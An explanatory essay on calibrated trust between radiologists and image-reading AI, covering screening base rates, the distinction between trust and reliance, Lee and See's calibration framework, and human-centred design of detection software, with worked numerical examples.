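# Appropriate trust in human-AI collaboration, and its use in radiology

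## How radiologists work with AI, and what trust means in that work

Appropriate trust means that a person's trust in an automated aid matches what the aid can do, both overall and from case to case. The idea comes from research on automation in places such as cockpits and control rooms, where an operator can trust a machine too much and follow it into an error, or trust it too little and fail to benefit from a good one. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, have worked for decades with image-reading software, formerly called computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD) and now called AI. Some researchers in the field argue that designers of this software should aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. Whether they are right depends largely on how radiologists use the software, so it helps to follow one examination from start to finish.

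### One mammogram, from the X-ray room to the report

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. A technologist presses each breast between a plastic plate and the detector, which spreads the tissue out and keeps it still, and takes two views, one from above and one at a slant. The radiologist views the images in pairs, right breast beside left, to compare the two sides. UNC's *Screening Need To Knows* (2018), a teaching handout, lists what she looks for: masses, asymmetries, distortions in the tissue and specks of calcium. She then gives the examination a category on BI-RADS, the reporting scale of the American College of Radiology. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) explains that each category carries a recommendation. The woman returns to routine screening after a category 1 or 2, and is called back for more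 imaging, known as a recall, after a category 0.

In the United States, a single radiologist usually makes this decision. Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually settles the matter, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Double reading finds more cancers but takes twice the work, which is largely why screening services want AI.

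Software can sort the worklist before anyone has looked at the images. In emergency work, the purpose of sorting is speed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a hospital that let software move CT scans with suspected lung clots up the queue. For the scans that did show a clot, the mean time to a report fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In screening, sorting determines how much human attention a mammogram gets. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe versions in which the software clears the lowest-risk mammograms with no human reader, and another in which it only assigns each mammogram to one radiologist or two.

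AI is more familiar as an aid to the reading itself. The software outlines suspicious areas, rates how suspicious a finding is, or does both. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate its possible effect with two cases in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. A 71-year-old woman had an invasive cancer. Four of 14 radiologists recalled her when they read unaided, and 11 did when they could see the software's outline and score, but the other three still did not recall her. A 62-year-old woman had no cancer, and the number who wanted to recall her fell from 12 to seven with the software. These are textbook illustrations and are weak evidence about the average case.

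Software can also assess images independently. As a second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and a human arbitrates when the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. A service can instead add the software after the humans have finished, as the British GEMINI study did. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions shown on screen. Only these senior readers had to decide whether to believe the software.

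The last step is the report. Newer models that handle both images and text can draft it for the radiologist to correct, though as of August 2025 Schiaffino and colleagues knew of no clinical use of large language models in breast imaging. For breast AI in general, they advised that radiologists may choose whether to use it and may overrule it without giving a reason in the report. This leaves the radiologist to do all the weighing of the AI's output.

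### Why most flags are false alarms

How much weight a flag deserves depends partly on how accurate the reader is, whether human or software, and partly on how common the disease is among the women screened. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the group who have the disease, and in screening it is very low.

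Suppose 1,000 women come for screening and six of them have breast cancer. A reader catches five of the six and correctly clears about 90% of the others.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Cleared | 1 | 895 | 896 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and specificity is 895 out of 994, or 90%. Yet only five of the 104 flags point to a cancer, fewer than one in twenty. The other 99 are false positives. Healthy women so outnumber the rest that a 10% error rate among them swamps the handful of true findings. (A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 994 women in 1,000, which is why plain accuracy is a poor measure here.)

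The example is invented, but American practice looks much like it. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports on 1.84 million conventional digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists reached a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 90.2%, found 5.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and were right in 5.2% of their recalls. In England, a larger share of recalls are right. Screening services there referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023/24 and found 16,677 cancers (NHS England, 2025), so about one referral in four found cancer and the other three were false alarms. Part of the difference is that English screening, which invites women from 50 up to 71 every three years, finds more cancers per visit. It found 9.0 per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram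 hits 10-year high* (2026).

The same reader's flags would be right more often in a setting where cancer is more common. If 300 of the 1,000 women had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for women with worrying lumps, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 250 true flags and 70 false ones, so nearly four in five would be right. This matters for the evidence on trust because much of it comes from reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of images whose correct diagnoses the researchers already know. Those sets tend to contain far more disease than a screening clinic sees. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one study that used 120 chest X-rays, 60 of which showed malignant nodules. A radiologist who learned how far to trust a program's flags in that study would have to relearn it in screening.

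She would also find it hard to learn from daily work, because nearly all the mistakes she saw the tool make would be false alarms. In the example, a program with the reader's record would show her about a hundred false alarms for every cancer it failed to flag. Unless she spotted that cancer herself, she would hear of it only when somebody diagnosed it, perhaps months later and in another department.

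### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are different things, although everyday speech treats them as the same. Trust is a person's attitude that an aid will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could do harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output, whatever the person feels about it. Trustworthiness is the aid's actual capability on the task at hand.

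Radiologists may rely heavily on an AI program that they do not trust much. For example, a radiologist might have forty mammograms still to read at half past five. She thinks little of the program her hospital bought, but when it rates a mammogram as low risk, she looks at the images for only a few seconds because otherwise she would not finish. Researchers who gave her a questionnaire would class her as a sceptic, but if they checked her decisions, they would find that she agrees with the program nearly every time. Neither her low trust nor her high reliance shows how good the program is. It may be excellent on fatty breasts and poor on dense ones, whatever she thinks or does.

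Trust can also diverge from capability. The medical physicist Robert Nishikawa told Radiology Today that CAD designers face a dilemma. They want the program to find cancer without marking harmless areas that catch the eye. But a radiologist who sees such an area unmarked may conclude that the program misses things and start to ignore it, so reducing false marks could also reduce trust. *From resistance to reliance*, by Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, found that radiologists' trust depended not only on accuracy but also on how the tool fitted their workflow and on the credibility of the institutions involved.

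Reliance is appropriate when the radiologist follows the program where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong and her own judgment would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right and her own judgment is wrong. If both are wrong, agreeing with the program is an error but not over-reliance, since she would have made the same mistake alone. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what she would have decided without help, so some experiments have radiologists record an opinion before they see the program's output.

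Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. A radiologist may accept a mark on harmless tissue, or miss a cancer because the program did not mark it. A hurried radiologist might also miss an unmarked cancer from lack of time, without any bias towards the program.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes reliance as a spectrum from aversion to automation bias, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. This description is useful but can mislead, because how much a radiologist relies on a program matters less than whether she relies on it in the right cases. In the example above, a radiologist who dismissed all 104 of the program's flags would be right about 99 of them but would miss five cancers. One who followed half of the flags at random would be in the middle of the spectrum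 and could still expect to miss two or three of those cancers.

### Why the combination disappointed

In theory, a radiologist and a program should make a strong pair because their errors only partly overlap. People miss things through tiredness and lapses of perception, while programs fail on unfamiliar images or for lack of context. Suppose each catches five of the six cancers in the example and they miss different ones. A service could then catch all six by recalling every woman whom either flagged, but its false alarms could rise from 99 to as many as 198. To catch the extra cancer without the extra false alarms, the radiologist has to recognise when the program is right and she is wrong.

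Wiard Jorritsma and colleagues at the University of Groningen wrote in *Clinical Radiology* in 2015 that radiologists working with CAD performed worse than one would expect from how each performs alone. According to Health Imaging, they attributed this to how much radiologists trust the aid. A radiologist who trusts it too little under-relies on it and leaves much of its potential unused, while one who trusts it too much over-relies on it and makes errors she would not have made alone. This account treats trust as the cause of reliance, but the link may not always be so direct, for example when a radiologist is hurried.

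Human-AI collaboration has disappointed in other fields too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people with AI did no better than the better of the two alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes this demanding standard from the easier one of beating the unaided human, which people can meet by always following a program more accurate than themselves, without contributing anything to the decision. Radiologists do sometimes meet the easier standard. In a prostate MRI study with 61 readers and 360 scans, AI raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, but a comparison with unaided reading doesn't show whether the readers also beat the program.

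Researchers disagree about how to interpret the average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, points out that most of the experiments neglected conditions that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better when participants got this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. If lack of feedback explains the average, that offers little reassurance for screening, where feedback on a missed cancer comes late.

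Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, see radiologists both disregarding AI and relying on it too much. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in the Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

Researchers disagree about what to do in response. Advocates of appropriate trust think designers should build software that radiologists trust more in cases it can handle well and less in cases it can't. Others think developers and hospitals should focus on reliance instead of trust, and measure whether radiologists follow the software when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Topol and Rajpurkar would rather give the radiologist and the AI separate cases or separate steps, so that they seldom judge the same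 image together.

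## Calibrated trust as a design goal

Appropriate trust became a design goal because people who worked with automated machines kept making two opposite mistakes, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described as misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped them. *Trust in Automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004), gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the potential benefits.

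Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Screening software faces the same problem, because cancer is so rare that most flags are false. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever wasn't automated. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a radiologist who ignores her software may be reacting sensibly to a designer's or manager's bad decision.

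### From belief to behaviour

The definition of trust as an attitude, distinct from reliance, comes from Lee and See, who apply it to people as well as machines. Trust arises only when somebody depends on the person or machine, so a radiologist who can plainly see a broken rib is not trusting the program that outlines it.

Lee and See treated trust as an attitude. They adopted a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other researchers had defined trust as an intention, such as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the behaviour that follows, but Lee and See thought this would confuse trust with the many other things that affect what people do.

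Suppose a radiologist reads that a program found most of the lung nodules in a trial, and later sees it catch one she had missed. She forms beliefs about the program from this evidence. She comes to feel that she can count on it, and this attitude is trust. Her decision to go by its marks when she reads the afternoon's chest X-rays is an intention. Actually going by them is behaviour, which may depend on whether the marks load before she has finished with the image.

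Trust can lose its influence at either of the last two steps, when a user forms an intention to rely on an aid and when she acts on it. Her intention also depends on her workload, the risk she perceives, the effort of using the aid and especially her confidence in herself. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. In another study, researchers modelled automation on participants' behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in their own ability. A shortage of time or a wrong setting can also prevent a user from relying on an aid after she has decided to do so. Lee and See therefore hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Trust has most influence where a machine is too complex for anyone to understand fully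 and no written procedure covers the situation.

Reliance also affects trust. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller switches it off, and then has no chance to see it work well. A radiologist who disregards the program's marks still sees them, which ought to help her trust recover, at least where she soon learns whether they were right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

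Calibration is how closely a person's level of trust corresponds to the automation's level of capability. Lee and See illustrate it with a graph that has capability along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Above the line, trust exceeds capability and may lead to misuse. Below it, trust falls short and may lead to disuse. (Engineers also speak of calibration when they mean an AI's probability scores: the scores are calibrated if, say, 70% of the findings scored at 70% turn out to be real. That is a property of the program and has nothing to do with anybody's attitude.)

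A radiologist's trust in an AI program can be well calibrated on average but wrong for each task. For example, if a program finds 90% of lung nodules and 60% of subtle fractures, a radiologist who expects it to find 75% of each will trust it too little on nodules and too much on fractures.

| | Present | Program finds | She expects it to find | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 100 | 90 | 75 | 15 too few |
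| Subtle fractures | 100 | 60 | 75 | 15 too many |
| Both | 200 | 150 | 150 | none |

Across all 200 findings, the program does exactly as well as she expects, so her trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But she underestimates its nodule detection by 15 points, which puts her trust below the diagonal on the graph, and overestimates its fracture detection by 15 points, which puts her trust above it. When the program leaves an image unmarked, she will probably search too hard for nodules and not hard enough for fractures, since it misses 40 in 100 fractures and she expects it to miss 25.

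The match between her average trust and the program's accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If she moves to a trauma unit where the 200 findings consist of 20 nodules and 180 fractures, the program will find 18 of the nodules and 108 of the fractures, or 63% overall. If her trust stays at 75%, it will be 12 points too high, even though the program hasn't changed.

Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. The program's capability differs by 30 points between the two kinds of finding, but her trust is the same for both, so it has no resolution. On the graph, poor resolution appears as a wide range of capability matched to a narrow range of trust. A colleague who trusted the program at 80% for nodules and 70% for fractures would have the same perfect average but somewhat better resolution. Resolution seems to vary between people, since Lee and See cite studies in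 which trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some people and relatively little for others.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. It is unrelated to the diagnostic specificity of a reader or a program. A radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity judges the nodule detector and the fracture detector separately. The radiologist in the example has low functional specificity because she has a single opinion of the whole product. Separate opinions would not guarantee good resolution, because she might trust the nodule detector at 76% and the fracture detector at 74%. But people can form separate opinions. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

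Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. If a nodule detector does worse on blurred bedside X-rays, a radiologist's trust should fall for those images and recover for the next clear one. In practice, trust tends to lag. In earlier work, Lee and his colleague Neville Moray modelled trust with an equation in which it adjusts gradually after a fault, changing most at the start. The model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Suppose a software update reduces nodule detection from 90% to 60%, and the gap between a radiologist's trust and the program's detection rate halves each month. Her trust would fall from 90% to 75% after one month and to 67.5% after two, so she would still over-trust the program, but by less each month.

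### What trust rests on, and what designers should show

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. They adapted these categories from ability, integrity and benevolence, the bases of trust between people in earlier research. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that a machine has no intentions and so cannot be benevolent. Purpose therefore refers to the intentions of its designers.

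Performance information describes what the automation does, such as how many nodules a program has found and in which patients. Process information describes how it works, for instance whether it compares today's image with last year's. Purpose information describes why its developers built it. A radiologist who knows the developers intended a program for adults has reason to doubt its results on a child, even if she has never seen it fail on one.

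Trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of three things: a program's performance, how it works, or what it is for. Radiologists have no experience of a newly installed program's performance, so their trust may rest almost entirely on what the developer says it is for. Knowing how the program works becomes useful once it starts to make mistakes. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A program that always misses fractures near a joint might therefore be easier to work with than one that misses slightly fewer fractures but in unpredictable places.

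They first advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Designers should show how the automation has performed in the past and how its performance depends on the situation. They should also reveal intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and explain what the automation is for. Training should cover the automation's expected reliability and the conditions that change it. The radiologist in the example would see the 90% and the 60% separately, instead of a single figure of 75%.

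Lee and See recommend simpler algorithms because people understand them more easily. This might mean giving up capability, but they suggest that a less capable machine might sometimes produce better results with its operator, a question they leave for research. For some time-critical decisions, they would give the automation the final say, so no one has to judge in the moment whether to trust it.

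They called their guidance tentative, and most of the experiments behind it used simplified simulations of real systems. Researchers have since run many more experiments, but few in conditions like those of a radiology department. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. It found no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

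### Trust with the right cause

Things unrelated to capability also affect people's trust. Lee and See report that readers found a research article more trustworthy if it came with a formal photograph of its author, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A radiologist might likewise trust a good program because its screens look professional, in which case her trust would match its capability only by luck.

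*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, meaning that a change in trustworthiness could change the trust. In the paper's example, a well-funded company builds both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Because the two often go together, a user who judges the model by its interface will often be right. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model became less accurate behind the same interface.

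Jacovi and Miller describe an experiment to estimate how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure the trust, deliberately make the model worse or better, and measure the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A hospital could do this safely with archived images. But Jacovi and Miller also hold that trust exists only where the user perceives a risk, and a radiologist who reads old images for an experiment can't harm anyone. Her ratings of the model might therefore be poor evidence of her trust in it on a working day.

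Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust, which roughly correspond to process and performance. A user may trust a model because she can follow its reasoning and it agrees with what she considers good reasoning. Or she may trust it because of its results in an evaluation. In that case she is trusting the evaluation, so the test cases have to resemble the ones she will meet.

### Competing definitions

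In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found no single definition of appropriate trust. They note that researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

The collected definitions differ in more than wording. Several require a person's trust to match the system's reliability, or the likelihood that it will do what she expects. Under others, trust was appropriate if she followed the system when it was right and did not follow it when it was wrong. One definition combines both criteria.

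These two definitions can classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose a radiologist knows that a program reads 90% of a certain kind of image correctly. She follows it on 100 such images, and it is right on 90 of them. If appropriate trust means matching the program's reliability, her trust was appropriate every time. If it depends on the outcome, her trust was appropriate 90 times and inappropriate 10 times, although she had the same information and did the same thing each time. The outcome definition describes behaviour, so it fits appropriate reliance better than appropriate trust.

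Mehrotra and colleagues favour calling trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They accept that such trust need not be warranted. An online shopper who trusts a site because of its polished design may happen to trust it the right amount. This seems correct as a definition, but designers have a reason to want trust that is also warranted, because trust that matches by luck will stop matching when the system's trustworthiness changes.

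### What trust can match on a single case

A radiologist cannot match her trust to the program's capability from case to case. On any one X-ray, the program's output is either right or wrong, and she cannot know which when she decides whether to follow it. If she did know, she would not need the program. She could match her trust to the program's average capability overall, but she would then be as wrong about nodules and fractures as the radiologist with 75% trust in both.

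A radiologist should match her trust in a program to how often it is right on cases she can recognise as the same kind. Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting a model to be correct is different from trusting its general performance, and that the user needs access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. They imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question and is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is right on 45 of 50 images from a new scanner and only 5 of 50 from an old one. A radiologist who knew this could accept its answers for the new scanner, reverse them for the old one, and be right on 90 of the 100 images.

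She would still be wrong ten times, but this would not show that her trust was misplaced. Lee and See write, in discussing how people monitor machines, that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect.

I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the goal more modest. Trust can vary only between kinds of case that the user can tell apart. If the fractures a program misses look the same to a radiologist as the ones it finds, 60% is the best level of trust she can have for all of them, unless the program gives her another sign, such as a confidence score.

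Dividing the cases more finely also leaves fewer past examples of each kind. A hospital might want to know how well its program detects fractures in elderly patients with thin bones who are X-rayed at the bedside. If the hospital has ten such cases and the program found eight of the fractures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Advising a radiologist to match her trust to the program's capability doesn't help much when the estimate of that capability is so uncertain.

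Finally, even if the radiologist's trust in the program is perfectly calibrated, she needs an accurate idea of her own ability before she can decide whether to follow it. Suppose the program is right about 60% of a certain kind of image. When they disagree, she should generally follow it if she would be right about 50% of those images unaided, but overrule it if she would be right about 80%. The people who had less confidence in a machine that performed exactly as well as they did show how easily self-assessment can go wrong.

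## The argument for human-centred design of radiology AI

A radiologist can match her trust only to kinds of case that she can tell apart, and what she can tell apart depends partly on what the software shows her. If every mark on an X-ray looks the same, she has no reason to trust one more than another. Human-centred designers start from the people who will use a tool and the conditions they work in, and shape the tool to fit. The argument that developers of radiology AI should work this way has four steps:

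1. A radiologist and a program together do worse than one would expect from how each does alone.
2. Misplaced trust is a main cause.
3. What the interface and the training reveal about the program affects how well trust matches its capability.
4. Developers should therefore design for the radiologist's judgment, and not only for the algorithm's accuracy.

The first three steps are empirical claims that experiments could disprove. The fourth is a recommendation. It assumes that the patient's final diagnosis matters more than the program's score on a test set, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that better design can improve the diagnosis more than a better algorithm or a different division of work can, which is much less certain.

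### How well the evidence supports each step

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI*, three inexperienced readers looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans with and without computer-aided diagnosis (CAD). With CAD, they found more of the clinically significant cancers, and their average reading time fell from 170 seconds to 66. But the program alone was significantly more sensitive than the readers who used it, because they rejected many of its correct marks. In an earlier study, experienced readers with CAD matched the program's sensitivity, so this loss of sensitivity seems to depend on who is reading.

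The evidence that trust is to blame is weaker. The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' attitudes to AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. But clinicians can also reject good advice for other reasons. In the prostate study, the readers usually discarded small lesions that the program's colour-coded maps represented poorly. A reader who can't make out a lesion on the map may well reject it even if she trusts the program.

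That example supports better design even without the claim about trust. If the maps were the problem, clearer maps might have saved some of those marks however much the readers trusted the software. There could therefore still be a case for human-centred design if trust were only a minor cause, although designers would have less reason to focus on trust.

*Developing personalized decision support tools in radiology*, published by SPIE, describes how CAD often made radiologists more accurate but sometimes had no measurable effect or even did harm. For a long time, CAD researchers responded by trying to improve the accuracy of the software alone, and paid much less attention to the people who used it.

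Helping radiologists judge a program's marks might find more cancers than improving its algorithm. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers unaided. A program marks 15 of the 20 she missed, but she accepts only a third of those marks, bringing the total to 85. If engineers improve the program until it marks 18 of the 20, and she still accepts a third, the total rises to 86. If they leave the algorithm alone and a better display helps her recognise two-thirds of the correct marks, it rises to 90. This gain would be worth much less if she also accepted more of the false marks.

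### The radiologist and CAD as a diagnostic team

Jorritsma and colleagues made this argument for radiology in their 2015 review. They called the radiologist and the CAD system a diagnostic team, and compared it to two radiologists who read the same images. Two radiologists who disagree about a shadow can ask each other how sure they are and why, and after a few years each knows what the other tends to miss. A conventional CAD program only marked the image, without giving a confidence level or a reason.

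The radiologist and the software work together differently in the two kinds of CAD. With detection software, the radiologist reads the image unaided, then reviews the program's marks and decides which to take seriously. With diagnosis software, she picks out a suspicious structure herself, and the program rates how likely it is to be malignant or assigns it to a category. She then decides how much the result should change her opinion.

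One of four proposals by Jorritsma and colleagues, reported in Health Imaging, was to display a confidence rating with each mark. Conventional software marks whatever meets a fixed criterion, so a shadow that barely meets it gets the same mark as an obvious tumour. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2019), which repeats much of the argument, warns that this may bias doctors' decisions. With ratings, a radiologist could trust a mark rated at 95% more than one rated at 55%, which would improve what Lee and See call the resolution of her trust. But the ratings would have to be accurate, or she might over-trust highly rated marks, which she would be least likely to question.

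Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, had already tested a mammography workstation with a rating of this kind. When the reader queried a spot on the image, the program displayed any finding it had made there, with its malignancy rating. The reader queries only spots she already suspects, so false marks can't draw her eye to harmless tissue. But a tool used only in this way can't alert her to a cancer she hasn't noticed.

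Jorritsma and colleagues also wanted radiologists to know how the program works and when it is likely to fail. This is a global rationale, because it covers the whole program rather than a single output. They expected this knowledge to keep obvious errors from undermining trust. For example, a nipple can cast a shadow on a chest X-ray that resembles a lung nodule. A radiologist who sees the program mark such a shadow may decide that the program is useless. If she knows that it classifies shadows by shape without considering anatomy, she can dismiss that mark and still take the others seriously. The same knowledge should make her trust the program less near the nipples, where it is less reliable.

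The evidence for their proposal of a local rationale, a reason for each decision, has a weakness. They noted that users generally prefer to see such reasons and that reasons increase trust, both self-reported and objectively measured. But more trust is an improvement only if users trusted the program too little before. To make trust more appropriate, the reasons have to look worse when the program is wrong. A radiologist who sees that the program based its diagnosis of pneumonia on the edge of a rib has grounds to reject that diagnosis. If the program highlights a plausible patch of lung whether it is right or wrong, she may trust it more in both cases.

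Finally, they proposed telling radiologists how well the program had performed on each type of lesion. Separate figures should keep a radiologist's good or bad experience with one type of lesion from affecting their trust in the program on another. This could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, whereas a global rationale that makes errors seem excusable, or a local rationale that always sounds convincing, might only raise trust.

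Jorritsma and colleagues thought that such information had made trust in CAD more appropriate, but acknowledged that "all evidence to date is circumstantial". They called for research on whether the changes would improve the calibration of trust and on how best to present the information. Their proposals are therefore best read as well-reasoned hypotheses.

### Appropriate trust in medical informatics

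Researchers in medical informatics, who study how health services use information and computers, applied the same idea to clinical AI in general. Few AI systems had entered routine care, and many people blamed a lack of trust. In *Trust in AI*, Benda, Novak and colleagues (2021) argued that the field should learn from research on automation and aim for appropriate trust, rather than try to make clinicians trust AI more. This trust would be based on what a tool is for, how it arrives at its recommendations and how well it performs "in the given context".

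These are Lee and See's three bases of trust, but the words "in the given context" matter a great deal in medicine, because a program that performs well at the hospital where its developers tested it may do worse at another with older scanners or sicker patients. The paper is a perspective, so it offers an argument and a conceptual model but no new experiment. Its subtitle gives appropriate reliance as the goal of design, while its abstract gives appropriate trust. A design that achieves one may not achieve the other.

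The trust a tool requires also depends on whether the user can check its output. For *Trust and stakeholder perspectives on the implementation of AI tools*, Bergquist, Rolandsson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 19 of whom worked directly with radiology AI. They point out that when a program outlines a structure on a scan, a doctor can see whether the outline is right, so she probably needs less trust in the program. But if the scans differ from those the developers used, an individual doctor may be unable to check the output. The hospital then has to supply other grounds for trust, such as a way to trace how the program reached its result.

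### One tool for a specialist and a junior doctor

If appropriate trust depends on context, one set of displays and warnings is unlikely to suit everyone. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explored this with a chest X-ray tool still in development. The study held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, from small clinics to a hospital with more than 100 radiologists. Early participants discussed mock-ups, while later ones used working prototypes to read X-rays with and without AI and adjusted the settings to suit their practice.

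The researchers concluded that a hospital or its radiologists should be able to configure what the AI does, which findings it looks for, the level of certainty required to flag one, and how it displays its reasons. A radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital wanted the software to sort the queue, so that an urgent X-ray would not be the hundredth one read that day. Sorting would hardly matter with only five X-rays to read. A radiologist at a small Danish imaging clinic wanted a second opinion instead, because a missed tumour might go unnoticed until the patient came back weeks or years later.

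The prototype's output was sometimes correct but not useful. On one X-ray it detected three findings, including a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung and can be life-threatening. The radiologist explained that the X-ray might not be urgent. If the patient's doctors already knew about the pneumothorax and it was shrinking, the X-ray was only a check on the treatment. The prototype could not make this distinction because it had no access to the patient's history. A radiologist might well learn to ignore its alarms even if they were all accurate.

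Senior and junior radiologists differed just as markedly. The seniors took a minute or two over a chest X-ray and found it tedious to review marks on obvious findings. They wanted a safety net that would compare their written report with the AI output and alert them to anything they had left out. The juniors could spend tens of minutes on one image, and a senior usually had to approve their reports. One junior wanted to form an opinion first, then see everything the AI had found and examine any disagreement critically.

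Suppose a hospital uses the same tool for a thoracic radiologist, who specialises in the chest, and for a junior doctor who reads X-rays alone at night until a senior checks her reports in the morning. Following these preferences, a designer might configure it like this:

| Setting | Thoracic radiologist, daytime | Junior doctor, night |
|---|---|---|
| When AI output appears | After she writes her report, if she omitted a finding | After she records her own opinion, on every X-ray |
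| Findings included | Subtle ones, such as small nodules | Obvious ones as well |
| Certainty required | Her own choice for each finding | High for most findings |
| Explanation | A brief visual marker | A marker and a fuller explanation |

The hardest setting to choose for the junior doctor is how certain a prediction must be before the program shows it. Both junior and senior radiologists in the study thought juniors should see only high-certainty predictions, because doubtful ones would confuse them. But radiologists also wanted the program to flag even a doubtful pneumothorax, since the patient might need a chest tube. The junior doctor has good reasons for both preferences when she works at night without a senior beside her.

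Suppose that four of the next 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax. With a high threshold, the program marks three of them and one healthy lung. With a low threshold, it marks all four and 12 healthy lungs. Only a quarter of those 16 marks are right, and if they all look alike, the junior doctor has no basis for trusting one more than another. If the program uses the same algorithm but labels the marks by certainty, she sees four high-certainty marks, three of them right, and 12 doubtful ones, one of them right. She can then act quickly on the first group and ask the senior on call to look at the second.

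The thoracic radiologist's settings could create a different problem by making the program seem much worse to her than it is. If she sees the AI output only when it disagrees with her report, she never sees it for the many X-rays on which both were right, and much of the output she does see may be false alarms. A regular summary of the program's performance on each type of finding, as Jorritsma and colleagues proposed, would help her judge it more fairly.

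Zając and colleagues studied what radiologists wanted, so their results can't show whether the preferred settings would improve diagnoses. Radiologists also struggled to choose a threshold. Even after the researchers added an estimate of the false positives, a junior radiologist called the choice arbitrary, having no idea what effect it would have. Several wanted to try different thresholds in real work first. Free choice is also risky because an overconfident radiologist might switch off the help she most needs.

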